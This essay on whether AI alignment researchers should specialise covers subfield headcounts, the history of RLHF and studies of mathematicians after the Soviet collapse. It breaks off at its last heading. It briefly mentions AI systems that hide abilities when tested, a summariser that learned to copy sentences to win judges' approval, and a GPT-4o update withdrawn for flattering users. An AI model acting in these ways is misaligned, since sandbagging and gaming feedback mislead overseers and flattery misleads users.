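# Specialising in one alignment subfield: how depth leads to impact and how expertise becomes obsolete

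## What it means to specialise in alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems aim at what people want. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes misaligned systems as those that "aim to do things that we don't want them to do". Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety. Arb Research's survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses that wider name for technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. AI safety also includes AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from a system safely even if it is misaligned. Many researchers work on both alignment and control, and the existing headcounts cover technical AI safety as a whole.

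Alignment work falls into subfields, clusters of research with their own problems, methods and literature. Five of them account for much of it:

- Mechanistic interpretability: the study of a neural network's internal computations with the aim of explaining its behaviour.
- Learning from human preferences: training models towards outputs that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns people's preferences and then scores the outputs of the first.
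- Scalable oversight: the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In one proposal, debate, two systems argue against each other before a judge.
- Agent foundations: mathematical and philosophical research on what ideal agents are and how they reason.
- Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can finish long tasks alone or hides its abilities when it detects a test.

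The field can also be divided in other ways. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts with risk assessment, which includes evaluations, and then covers the specification, design and verification of systems. Arb Research splits interpretability alone into more than a dozen agendas. The boundaries between subfields are therefore conventions, but they matter because people read, hire and review largely within them.

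### Specialists and generalists

A specialist concentrates on one subfield, a generalist works across several, and most researchers fall somewhere in between. The names Arb Research lists under each agenda show some of this range. Vanessa Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, where the goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. Arb Research estimates that this agenda has three full-time workers. Jacob Steinhardt is listed under at least five agendas, including the training of finished models, the extraction of knowledge that a model does not report, and AI systems that explain other AI systems. The comparison is rough because Steinhardt leads a research group, so his entries partly reflect his students' and colleagues' work.

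Whether someone counts as a specialist also depends on how finely the field is divided. A researcher who works only on sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few, hopefully meaningful, features) is narrow even within interpretability. A colleague who works across all of interpretability is a generalist compared with that researcher, but a specialist compared with someone who alternates between interpretability and evaluations.

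### Four layers of expertise

A researcher who spends four years on mechanistic interpretability, for example, acquires several kinds of expertise together, but may later lose some and keep others.

Part of her expertise is knowing which features other teams have found in which models, which findings failed to replicate, and which questions are still open. This puts her at the research frontier, the edge of what the subfield has established, which a newcomer must reach before adding to it. Keeping up takes steady work. For 2025, Arb Research listed 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and 33 more on reverse engineering, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside a network.

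She also knows how to use the subfield's methods and tools. She can train a sparse autoencoder, or fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. She can copy activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether that activity causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it. Much of this skill is ordinary engineering, such as getting large models to run and noticing when a bug has produced a promising result. Someone can have these engineering skills without knowing the subfield's results. 80,000 Hours suggests that strong software engineers could apply for some empirical safety roles without a background in machine learning.

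Her research taste is her judgement about which questions are worth asking and which results to trust. Suppose a junior colleague shows her a set of features that look meaningful. Anna asks whether the same method would find equally meaningful features in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If it would, the features are little evidence of what the model learned in training. She learned to ask this from seeing how several attractive results failed. 80,000 Hours notes that people who lead research need more taste and theoretical understanding, while those who carry out projects need above all to program well.

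The last layer is her reputation with collaborators. A company's safety team answers her emails and may give her early access to a model. Good students apply to work with her, and a funder who cannot judge her proposal in detail can ask people who know her earlier work. Unlike the other three layers, her reputation depends on what other people know about her. If Anna moved to agent foundations, she would keep her memory and habits of judgement, but few people there would have reason to trust her yet.

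The layers support one another. Taste comes largely from working with results and tools, and reputation usually comes from using all of these well in public. But one layer can lose its value while others keep theirs. A new model architecture might suddenly make some of Anna's tools useless but leave her judgement intact, or a rival method might make the literature she knows uninteresting while her collaborators still trust her.

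### Impact and its stand-ins

Anna spent four years on interpretability to have an impact, rather than to be an expert for its own sake. Impact here means the difference a person's work makes to the safety of AI, compared with what would have happened without them.

Suppose Anna develops a way to detect when a model is lying, and a company starts using it in June. If another team would have reached the same method by September, her impact is three months of earlier use, plus whatever others could build with the method in that time. This may be a great deal if those months fall at a dangerous moment, but otherwise very little. Her work would have had far more impact if nobody else had been close.

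To count as impact, work must also affect safety. A result may impress interpretability researchers, but it has no impact in this sense until it changes how someone trains, tests or deploys a model, perhaps through later work that builds on it. Impact can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns of a real risk of doing harm in such jobs, and reports that researchers disagree so strongly that some think others' strategies increase the danger. For example, a lie detector that works on test models but fails on the system that matters could make a company overconfident.

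Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anna had chosen otherwise, so people fall back on things they can count. Citations are the most convenient, since they exist for nearly every paper. But they measure attention from other researchers, so papers in larger subfields tend to get more of them, and a flawed paper can collect citations from people refuting it. Citation counts also don't account for what a rival team would have published anyway. Some useful work is barely counted. Arb Research remarks that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, the long documents that accompany its models, and decisions inside a company may leave no public trace. Arb Research says its own survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about.

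Job offers are also an imperfect measure of impact. A post at a leading company shows that the employer preferred Anna to the other applicants, but not how much worse the next applicant would have been. Her impact depends partly on that difference and on what the next applicant did instead. Employers may also want skills for reasons other than safety. Citations and job offers are still evidence, and often the only evidence available, but a researcher who treats them as the goal will drift towards crowded topics and marketable skills.

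### How many people work on what

Whether someone else would have done the work depends partly on how many others are working nearby. The newest detailed counts date from 2025. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September, estimates that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs; two half-time researchers make one) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, estimated the staff of each and assigned each to one category. His technical list has 620 active FTEs, and the curve he fitted to the data since 2010 shows growth of 21 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, the technical total would have reached about 750 by September 2026.

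Arb Research works agenda by agenda and mostly gives wide ranges. The table sets its figures beside sums from McAleese's list.

| Subfield | McAleese, active FTEs | Arb Research, nearest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 122 (all interpretability) | 100–200 on reverse engineering; 50–100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods |
| Learning from human preferences | no category of its own | over 500 "in some sense", counting companies' post-training teams |
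| Scalable oversight | inside a miscellaneous category | 2–20 on weaker models supervising stronger ones; no figure for debate |
| Agent foundations | 8 | no figure; 1–10 on the neighbouring problem of agents that modify themselves |
| Evaluations | 100 | 183 papers and posts listed |

These numbers are rough. McAleese classes all 40 FTEs he counts at Anthropic as interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for control, alignment evaluations and several other topics. He classes Google DeepMind's 30 as miscellaneous, although some of them do interpretability. He also lists Apart Research twice. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many university researchers and Chinese institutes; McAleese accepted the point. Arb Research's staff say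 that they are non-specialists in almost all the areas they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. A reader commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that one entry gave invented titles for three real publications.

The orders of magnitude are probably right despite all this. Something like a hundred people work on interpretability, a similar number on evaluations, and perhaps ten on agent foundations. Learning from human preferences is either the largest subfield or a tiny one, depending on whether the count includes company teams that do safety work while tuning commercial products.

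McAleese lists eight people in agent foundations, so one departure would remove an eighth of that subfield's recorded workforce, compared with less than one per cent in interpretability. The work of someone who left agent foundations is therefore more likely to go undone. This doesn't establish that the work would have made AI safer, and researchers in the two subfields would disagree about whether it would.

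### A moving object of study

Alignment researchers specialise in systems that companies keep replacing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for the ability of language models. According to its 2026 analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks, and none of the 17 held it for a hundred days.

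At that pace, the leading model will change about seven times during a year-long research project. This figure somewhat overstates the turnover, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch AI says that some of the tenures would be moderately longer under a stricter rule. More importantly, the index measures what models can do. Two models with very different scores may have much the same internal design, in which case most of what Anna knows about one will help her with the other. When a new model takes the lead, she has to find out for herself whether it differs from the previous one in ways that matter to her expertise.

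A specialist outside the AI companies can look inside only those models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. In Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scores 152.7. That is close to the 153.8 of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and well below the 161.3 of GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model when GLM-5.2 came out. An independent specialist therefore studies roughly the frontier of six months earlier and hopes that the findings will apply to newer models.

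In her four years, Anna gained results, tools, judgement and a circle of people who trust her. She could have used some of that time to learn to design evaluations or follow the work on oversight, and she can foresee only a few of the changes that will affect how useful her knowledge is in another four years. When is depth worth the time it takes and the risk that it will become obsolete?

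## How deep expertise leads to impact

Depth can lead to impact in at least four ways. A specialist can reach the research frontier and add something new, build methods that other people use, be ready when a neglected problem becomes urgent, or train and direct other researchers. Any of these can fail. Learning from human preferences, which grew from a small safety specialism into a standard part of commercial AI, illustrates all four.

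### Reaching the research frontier

Anna could not have contributed to interpretability without first learning what others had found. The economist Benjamin Jones built a theory of innovation on this point in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered, and each generation's discoveries add to what the next must learn. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower area, but if they narrow their focus, they need teammates who know the rest.

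In Jones's model, the cost of an education is E = (b × D)^ε, where D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the share of it a person learns, and ε sets how quickly the cost rises. If two people spend the same on education and one field is twice as deep, the person in the deeper field learns half as large a share. An invention draws on all the knowledge in its field, so someone who knows a third of it needs two partners.

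In the 2008 manuscript of the article, Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors on a public records website, though he warns that these inventors are not a random sample.

| What Jones wanted to know | What he measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of teams | Inventors named on each patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |
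| Length of training | Age at first patent, among people who first appear after 1985 aged 25 to 35 | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialisation | Chance that a lone inventor's next patent, within three years, falls in a different technology class | Fell by about 6 per cent per decade |

Jones also compared technologies, estimating the depth of knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents in its chain of citations. Where that knowledge was deeper, teams were larger and lone inventors changed field less often. But people made their first invention at about 29 in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. Jones explains this by career choice. Fewer people enter a field that requires more learning until it pays as well as the others. As a result, people train for about as long in every field, and those in deep fields learn a narrower part of theirs.

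*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the idea that the burden of knowledge makes new ideas harder to find, and mentions wasteful scientific institutions as another possible cause of slow progress. Jones accepts that each of his findings could have some other cause, but his better argument comes from combining them. If the frontier were not advancing, people who trained for longer should know more fields, but they seem to know fewer.

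In alignment, where some literatures are only a few years old, the time it takes to reach the frontier may depend on what a newcomer already knows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the starting point of modern RLHF, lists ten earlier works on learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011. A capable newcomer could have read those in a few weeks. However, the project also required using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) with large neural networks, which takes much longer to master. A machine learning engineer might therefore reach such a frontier in months, while a philosopher might need years.

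Researchers would spend most of those years on general machine learning, which is useful in nearly every empirical subfield. So the burden of knowledge is a good reason for alignment researchers to learn machine learning properly and work in teams, but a weaker reason to spend years on one narrow literature while that literature is still short.

When the frontier of a subfield is quick to reach, it is also easier for others to reach. In Jones's model, crowding lowers the rate at which each person has new ideas. Reaching the frontier therefore doesn't lead to impact when many others are about to make the same discovery. It also doesn't lead to impact when the subfield's open questions have little to do with making AI safe.

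Some researchers have studied more directly whether specialists achieve more. The sociologist Erin Leahey studied samples of tenure-track academics in two disciplines for a 2007 article in the *American Sociological Review*. Academics who specialised more published more, those who published more were more visible, and those who were more visible earned more. But salary is a poor guide to impact, and the link between specialising and publishing doesn't show that specialising made academics more productive. Someone whose first papers go well has good reason to stay with the topic, so early success could lead to both the specialisation and the later papers.

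Later work complicates the link between specialisation and visibility. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) examined almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists who combined dissimilar disciplines published fewer papers, but their work received more attention. The paper calls such research high-risk and high-reward.

Raffaele Conti, Alfonso Gambardella and Myriam Mariani studied inventors. An early version of their work, in Conti's doctoral thesis, *Chance or Necessity?* (2011), covers 6,522 European inventors and 44,265 patents. It counts a patent as a breakthrough if it is among the 5 per cent most cited for its year and technology. The estimates imply that, other things equal, an inventor with twice as many earlier patents:

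- produces inventions about 64 per cent faster
- has odds about 10 per cent lower that any one invention is a breakthrough
- produces breakthroughs about 54 per cent faster.

Experienced inventors have more breakthroughs because they make more attempts. *Learning to be Edison* (Conti, Gambardella and Mariani, 2014) reports this pattern for 5,144 inventors.

Talented people might simply accumulate both more patents and more breakthroughs, so Conti also compared each inventor with the same person at other points in their career, which removes the effect of fixed talent. The advantage was larger in this comparison. When an inventor's past patents doubled, their breakthrough rate slightly more than doubled. But an inventor's contacts may also grow with experience, and Conti says that the data cannot establish causation.

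Experience is also different from specialisation. Conti's estimates imply that, of two inventors with the same number of patents, one with all of them in a single technology produces breakthroughs about 23 per cent more slowly than one with half in each of two. The measure of specialisation is flawed because it treats anyone without a patent as fully specialised. Still, the evidence on inventors gives Anna a reason to keep doing research, but not to do all of it on one topic.

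### Building methods that others use

A specialist's discovery may matter most as a tool for people who never read the specialist literature. RLHF spread in this way.

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip, but anyone can tell which of two attempts is closer to one. Their method repeats four steps:

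1. The AI system attempts the task.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the clips scores that predict the person's choices.
4. The system trains to earn high scores, and new clips of its behaviour go to the person.

If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of R(A) and R(B), it predicts that the person will choose A with probability exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

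The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a system playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

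Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People now chose the best of four pieces of text. The team subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's writing drifted too far from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model could have received high scores for incoherent text of a kind that the reward model had not been trained to score.

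After 5,000 comparisons on style tasks, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86 per cent of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues call them "smart copiers". Judges preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, and that the models learned to copy as a result.

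Much of the same team returned to the problem in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), led by Nisan Stiennon. They worked far more closely with the people who made the comparisons and used larger models. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. This shows what depth can contribute, because the team had seen poor judgements spoil the earlier result and knew to work on the judgements as well as the algorithm.

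*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They first trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to imitate good answers written by people, and then applied RLHF. People preferred the answers of a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in nearly the same way. By 2023 Meta had collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

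Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better. They don't have that reason to adopt a method that makes a model safer but slower or less helpful, so it may go unused until a regulator requires it or a worried customer asks for it. Building tools also fails to have the intended impact when users adopt the useful part and ignore the safety part. A company can use RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant without checking whether the people giving feedback can spot a dangerous answer.

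### Being ready when a problem becomes urgent

In 2017 Christiano's group worked on games and simulated robots, and few companies had any use for the results. That changed in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often failed to do what users asked. OpenAI's customers now had this problem, and its researchers had spent three years working on how to train systems to do what people want. They had working code, had learned how to instruct the people who compared answers, and knew several ways the method could go wrong.

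Such readiness is valuable for the head start it gives. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues also trained a summarising model in 2019 on a reward learned from human judgements. Others would therefore probably have developed something like InstructGPT without OpenAI's specialists, though nobody can say how much later.

Specialists have less of an advantage when newcomers can reach the frontier quickly. If an able newcomer needs six months to catch up, a specialist who prepared for four years is only six months ahead when the problem becomes urgent. That lead may still matter a great deal if a company is about to release a dangerous system. It may also be longer than it looks, because papers rarely record everything a team has learned, such as how to instruct the people who judge answers.

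Preparation is wasted if the problem never becomes urgent, or if it appears in a form that the specialist's methods don't fit. Access to the problem also matters. The RLHF researchers worked at OpenAI, which needed their expertise. An equally skilled academic might have learned of the problem only when OpenAI published its solution.

### Training and directing other researchers

The author lists of these four papers suggest how expertise passed from one person to another. Christiano co-wrote all four. Stiennon shared the lead on the 2019 paper with Daniel Ziegler, then was first author of the 2020 paper. Ouyang was second author in 2020 and first in 2022. Twice in a row, someone with a large part in one project led the next, though author lists are only loose evidence of who taught whom.

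The senior authors went on to direct much larger efforts:

- Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic in 2021.
- Christiano left OpenAI that year and founded the Alignment Research Center. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
- Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-led a large alignment team, and then to Anthropic in 2024.
- Geoffrey Irving, a co-author in 2019, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

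None of these roles depended on RLHF remaining important. The researchers brought their judgement, their experience of running projects and the trust of people who had seen their work, which employers also look for when hiring senior researchers. But like Conti's inventors, they were unusually able, and some might have risen as far from another subfield.

A mentor's impact depends on what the students would otherwise have done. If Anna takes on a student who had an equally good offer elsewhere, she adds little. She adds much more if the student would have left the field, or would have spent two years on a method Anna knows is unsound. Mentors can also multiply their mistakes. If Anna is wrong about her own problem and directs five people to work on it, the field loses their time as well as hers.

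### A case chosen for its success

RLHF is the obvious example of alignment research that changed the industry, but an example chosen for its success is weak evidence of how often specialising leads to impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Christiano and others, 2016) described several problems for researchers to take up, including how to stop an AI system from causing side effects, such as knocking over a vase while crossing a room. Researchers spent years on ways to measure side effects, largely in small simulated worlds, but companies have not made these measures a standard part of training language models. Those researchers may have been just as skilled and persistent as the ones who developed RLHF. A fair estimate of the success rate would have to include everyone who specialised around 2017, and most of the unsuccessful ones are hard to find.

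Some critics argue that RLHF's success was harmful because it made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT drew money and talent into a race to build more powerful systems. RLHF's commercial value was foreseeable. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that learning goals from people could "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks).

Christiano argued against the critics in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He wrote that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising work that people cannot judge. He also thought RLHF had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because companies would soon have found it themselves or built a similar product by having models imitate good conversations. He believed that holding the method back would have hidden what the models could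 do and made later progress more sudden. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that imitation would have worked nearly as well.

If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's group did little to speed up commercial AI, but it also brought the safety benefits forward only slightly. The case for the group's impact then depends on what safety researchers did differently from a product team. They published failures as well as successes, and some went on to work on the problems that RLHF leaves open. This case is plausible, but it is much more modest than the claim that they gave the world a way to align AI.

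RLHF is still widely used, though companies now also use AI systems to give some of the feedback and, in mathematics and programming, often reward answers that pass an automatic check. The weakness that Ziegler's team found in 2019 has persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Someone who takes up learning from human preferences in 2026 also has many competitors, whereas Christiano's group had few in 2017.

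## When rapid change favours specialists

When a flood of new results reached some areas of mathematics around 1990, specialists in those areas gained on generalists. This is the best natural experiment on how rapid change affects the two groups, and it is evidence against the usual argument that rapid change favours breadth. According to that argument, if a new AI model takes the lead every few weeks, being able to do several kinds of work seems safer than depending on one narrow body of knowledge.

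### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

For decades, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the rest of the world. They needed permission to travel or publish abroad, and the authorities read their letters to American colleagues. They were strong in every part of mathematics, but had gone further in some subfields than in others, partly because a few great teachers drew generations of students to their own topics. When these restrictions ended, outsiders suddenly gained access to a large body of work on subjects such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but much less new work on subjects such as commutative rings.

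Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), used the collapse of the Soviet Union to compare specialists with generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000, who had each published at least four papers before the collapse, which the study dates to 1989. Specialists had published in only one of the 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Generalists were the most diversified tenth. This didn't require great breadth, since someone who had split ten papers evenly between two subfields was almost exactly at the threshold.

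The researchers ranked the subfields by how much Soviet mathematicians had contributed to them. They classed the tenth of mathematicians most exposed to Soviet work as working in fast areas and everyone else as working in slow ones. They measured output by counting each paper once, plus once for every later citation.

Their method, a triple difference, makes three comparisons:

1. It compares each mathematician's output before and after the collapse, which removes any fixed difference in talent.
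2. It compares the change for specialists with the change for generalists.
3. It compares that gap in fast areas with the same gap in slow areas. If specialists everywhere were falling behind for some unrelated reason, the slow areas would show it.

In slow areas, specialists' output fell by about 22 per cent relative to generalists'. In fast areas, their relative position was about 83 per cent better than in slow areas, so they gained about 43 per cent on generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). Generalists in fast areas also did 37 per cent worse than generalists in slow areas.

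The table combines these estimates. It sets the change in output for generalists in slow areas at 100 and gives the other changes relative to that.

| | Slow areas | Fast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Most of the shift came from generalists doing worse in fast areas. Specialists in fast areas did only about 16 per cent better than specialists in slow areas, and generalists in slow areas did best of all. The study is therefore a reason for people in a fast-moving field to specialise, but not a reason to move to such a field.

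The 83 per cent figure includes citations and uses the slow areas as its baseline. On a simple count of papers, the equivalent figure is 37 per cent. INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a popular summary by Bikard, instead describes the 83 per cent figure as specialists publishing 83 per cent more papers than generalists, relative to the decade before.

The 43 per cent is a relative gain, and specialists started from behind, so they did not end up 43 per cent ahead. Before the collapse, the average generalist had a citation-weighted total of about 62, against 45 for the average specialist. If the gap was equally wide in the fast areas, a relative gain of 43 per cent would have put specialists only about 4 per cent ahead. Teodoridis and colleagues also matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the collapse. In this matched sample, where the two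 groups started nearly equal, the same multiplication gives specialists in fast areas a relative gain of about 71 per cent.

The timing suggests that the Soviet results caused the change, because the gap between the groups showed no sign of moving in this direction before the collapse. The pattern also holds for the 5 per cent of papers most cited in their year.

### Why specialists might gain

Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, for help. He learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems, and told the *New York Times* in 1990 that it was "a whole new world". The answer would have been of little use to someone who had not spent years on the problem.

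Teodoridis and colleagues explain their results similarly. They assume that new ideas mostly combine existing ones. Suppose a subfield has ten useful ideas, which make 45 possible pairs. A specialist who has worked there for years may have tried most of those pairs. In a slow field she begins to run out of new combinations, while a generalist can bring in ideas from elsewhere.

Now suppose five new ideas arrive at once. There are then 105 possible pairs, 60 of them new. A specialist who knows the original ten ideas can explore all 60 once she has learned the five. A generalist who knew only four of the original ideas can explore 30 new pairs after learning the same five. If he is also trying to keep up with another field and learns only two, he can explore nine.

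Expertise can also make people slower to see a new approach. In a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, participants solved five problems with the same method, and none of them then found the much simpler solution to later problems. In another group, which Luchins warned to be careful after the first five, more than 60 per cent found it. A specialist therefore benefits from new ideas only if she notices when they call for a different method.

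The mathematicians' choice of collaborators may have added to the specialists' advantage. In slow areas, specialists' number of collaborators fell by about 10 per cent relative to generalists'. The estimates imply that this ratio of specialists' collaborators to generalists' was about 53 per cent higher in fast areas than in slow ones. Generalists in fast areas had about 23 per cent fewer collaborators than those in slow areas, mainly because they worked less with other generalists.

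These data don't measure how quickly anyone absorbed a Soviet theorem. Specialists may have attracted collaborators because they understood the new work sooner, or they may have produced more because they had more collaborators. Probably both happened, so a small initial advantage in knowledge could have grown. The same could happen in alignment, where the first researcher to understand a new model may find it easier to get students, funding and access to the next model.

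### New knowledge and new competitors

The Soviet collapse also hurt many mathematicians who might have been expected to benefit. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran studied 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the United States. They measured how closely each person's mix of fields before 1990 matched the Soviet mix, then compared output before and after 1992.

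American mathematicians whose fields overlapped more with Soviet mathematics lost more output. Someone whose mix of fields correlated perfectly with the Soviet mix would publish an estimated 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone whose mix was uncorrelated with it, a loss of about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in those years. Real losses were usually smaller, because few people came close to complete overlap. Even among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest correlation was 0.63.

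Mathematicians early in their careers were hurt most. For those with less than ten years' experience, the estimates imply that complete overlap roughly tripled the chance of giving up publishing at any given time. The effect was much smaller for those with at least 20 years' experience, but established mathematicians were still affected. Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by nearly a fifth.

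These findings and the specialists' gains can both hold, because the two studies make different comparisons. Borjas and Doran compared people in Soviet-style fields with people in other fields, while Teodoridis and colleagues also compared specialists with generalists in the same kind of area. A shock can reduce a whole field's output and still leave its specialists better off than its generalists. The samples differ too, since Borjas and Doran included people with only one paper and applied fields such as statistics.

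American mathematicians faced new competitors as well as new theorems. Borjas and Doran estimate that 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 each published on average 20 more papers than the typical American mathematician between 1992 and 2008. Full-time posts in American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates hardly grew, from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later.

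The Americans with the most overlap published about 1,000 fewer papers a year in 1992–1999 than their earlier careers would have predicted. Americans with the least overlap published more than predicted, and the émigrés contributed about 370 papers a year. The total number of papers published in the United States was close to the forecast, so the émigrés had largely replaced work that Americans would otherwise have done.

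Japan helps separate the effects of new knowledge from those of competition, because it had almost 5,000 mathematicians and received only seven émigrés. Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists in Japan's fast-changing areas still gained relative to generalists. Borjas and Doran found no significant loss among Japanese mathematicians with Soviet-style interests. These results suggest that new knowledge gave specialists their relative advantage, and that competition for jobs caused much of American mathematicians' losses.

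India complicates this explanation. It received eight émigrés, and its mathematicians competed for space in international journals about as much as Japan's did, yet Indian mathematicians with Soviet-style interests suffered a large loss. Borjas and Doran found that, across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were greater where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians competed more internationally. But ten countries is a small sample, and those two factors can't explain why India and Japan differed. Competition for journal space also reached countries that received no émigrés, so Japan shows the effect of new knowledge with fewer competitors rather than with none.

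Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* (2015) that some Americans responded by moving away from the fields that received many émigrés. Changing topic has its own drawback, the pivot penalty, which is the measured fall in a work's impact as it gets further from the researcher's earlier work.

The émigrés themselves had worked broadly. Those who went to the United States had published in a median of 5.5 fields, compared with two for the Americans already there. Prolific people have more chances to publish in several fields, so the difference doesn't show that breadth made the émigrés successful. But it does show that a specialist's strongest competitor may be someone who knows her field deeply and several others as well.

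How change affects Anna, the interpretability researcher, depends largely on whether it brings results she can use or people who can do her job. If a company publishes many findings about its models, her experience should help her build on them before others can. If the company instead hires 50 people to work on her exact question with better access to the models, much of her work may no longer make a difference, even if she keeps publishing.

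### Change that builds on expertise and change that destroys it

A correct proof stays correct forever, as Borjas and Doran point out, so the Soviet theorems did not make existing mathematics false. An expert on integral equations could keep everything she knew in 1989 and add the new results.

In a 1986 study of the airline, cement and minicomputer industries, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson called this kind of change competence-enhancing. It builds on what existing experts know, so their skills remain useful. Competence-destroying change requires new skills and makes the old ones obsolete. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, compares both kinds to punctuated equilibrium, a pattern from evolutionary biology in which short bursts of change interrupt long stable periods.

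The Soviet shock was clearly competence-enhancing for knowledge, although it also brought competitors. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in a scientific revolution, such as the one that followed Einstein's work in physics. When the foundations of a field change, specialists' problem-solving habits may no longer help them, and they may resist the change for longer than others do. A researcher deciding whether to specialise therefore needs to consider what kind of change to expect as well as how fast it will be.

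The same new technology can be competence-enhancing for some specialists and competence-destroying for others. GPT-3 was competence-enhancing for the group that had developed RLHF at OpenAI, because it gave them a powerful model to which they could apply methods they already understood. Large language models were competence-destroying for many specialists in natural language processing, who had built separate systems for separate language tasks.

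Experts whose skills become obsolete may still do well if they can acquire the new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in the search for cancer drugs, argues that access to the new competence matters as well as the loss of the old. In alignment, that access often depends on where someone works, as it did for the RLHF researchers at OpenAI.

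### What new AI models change for alignment specialists

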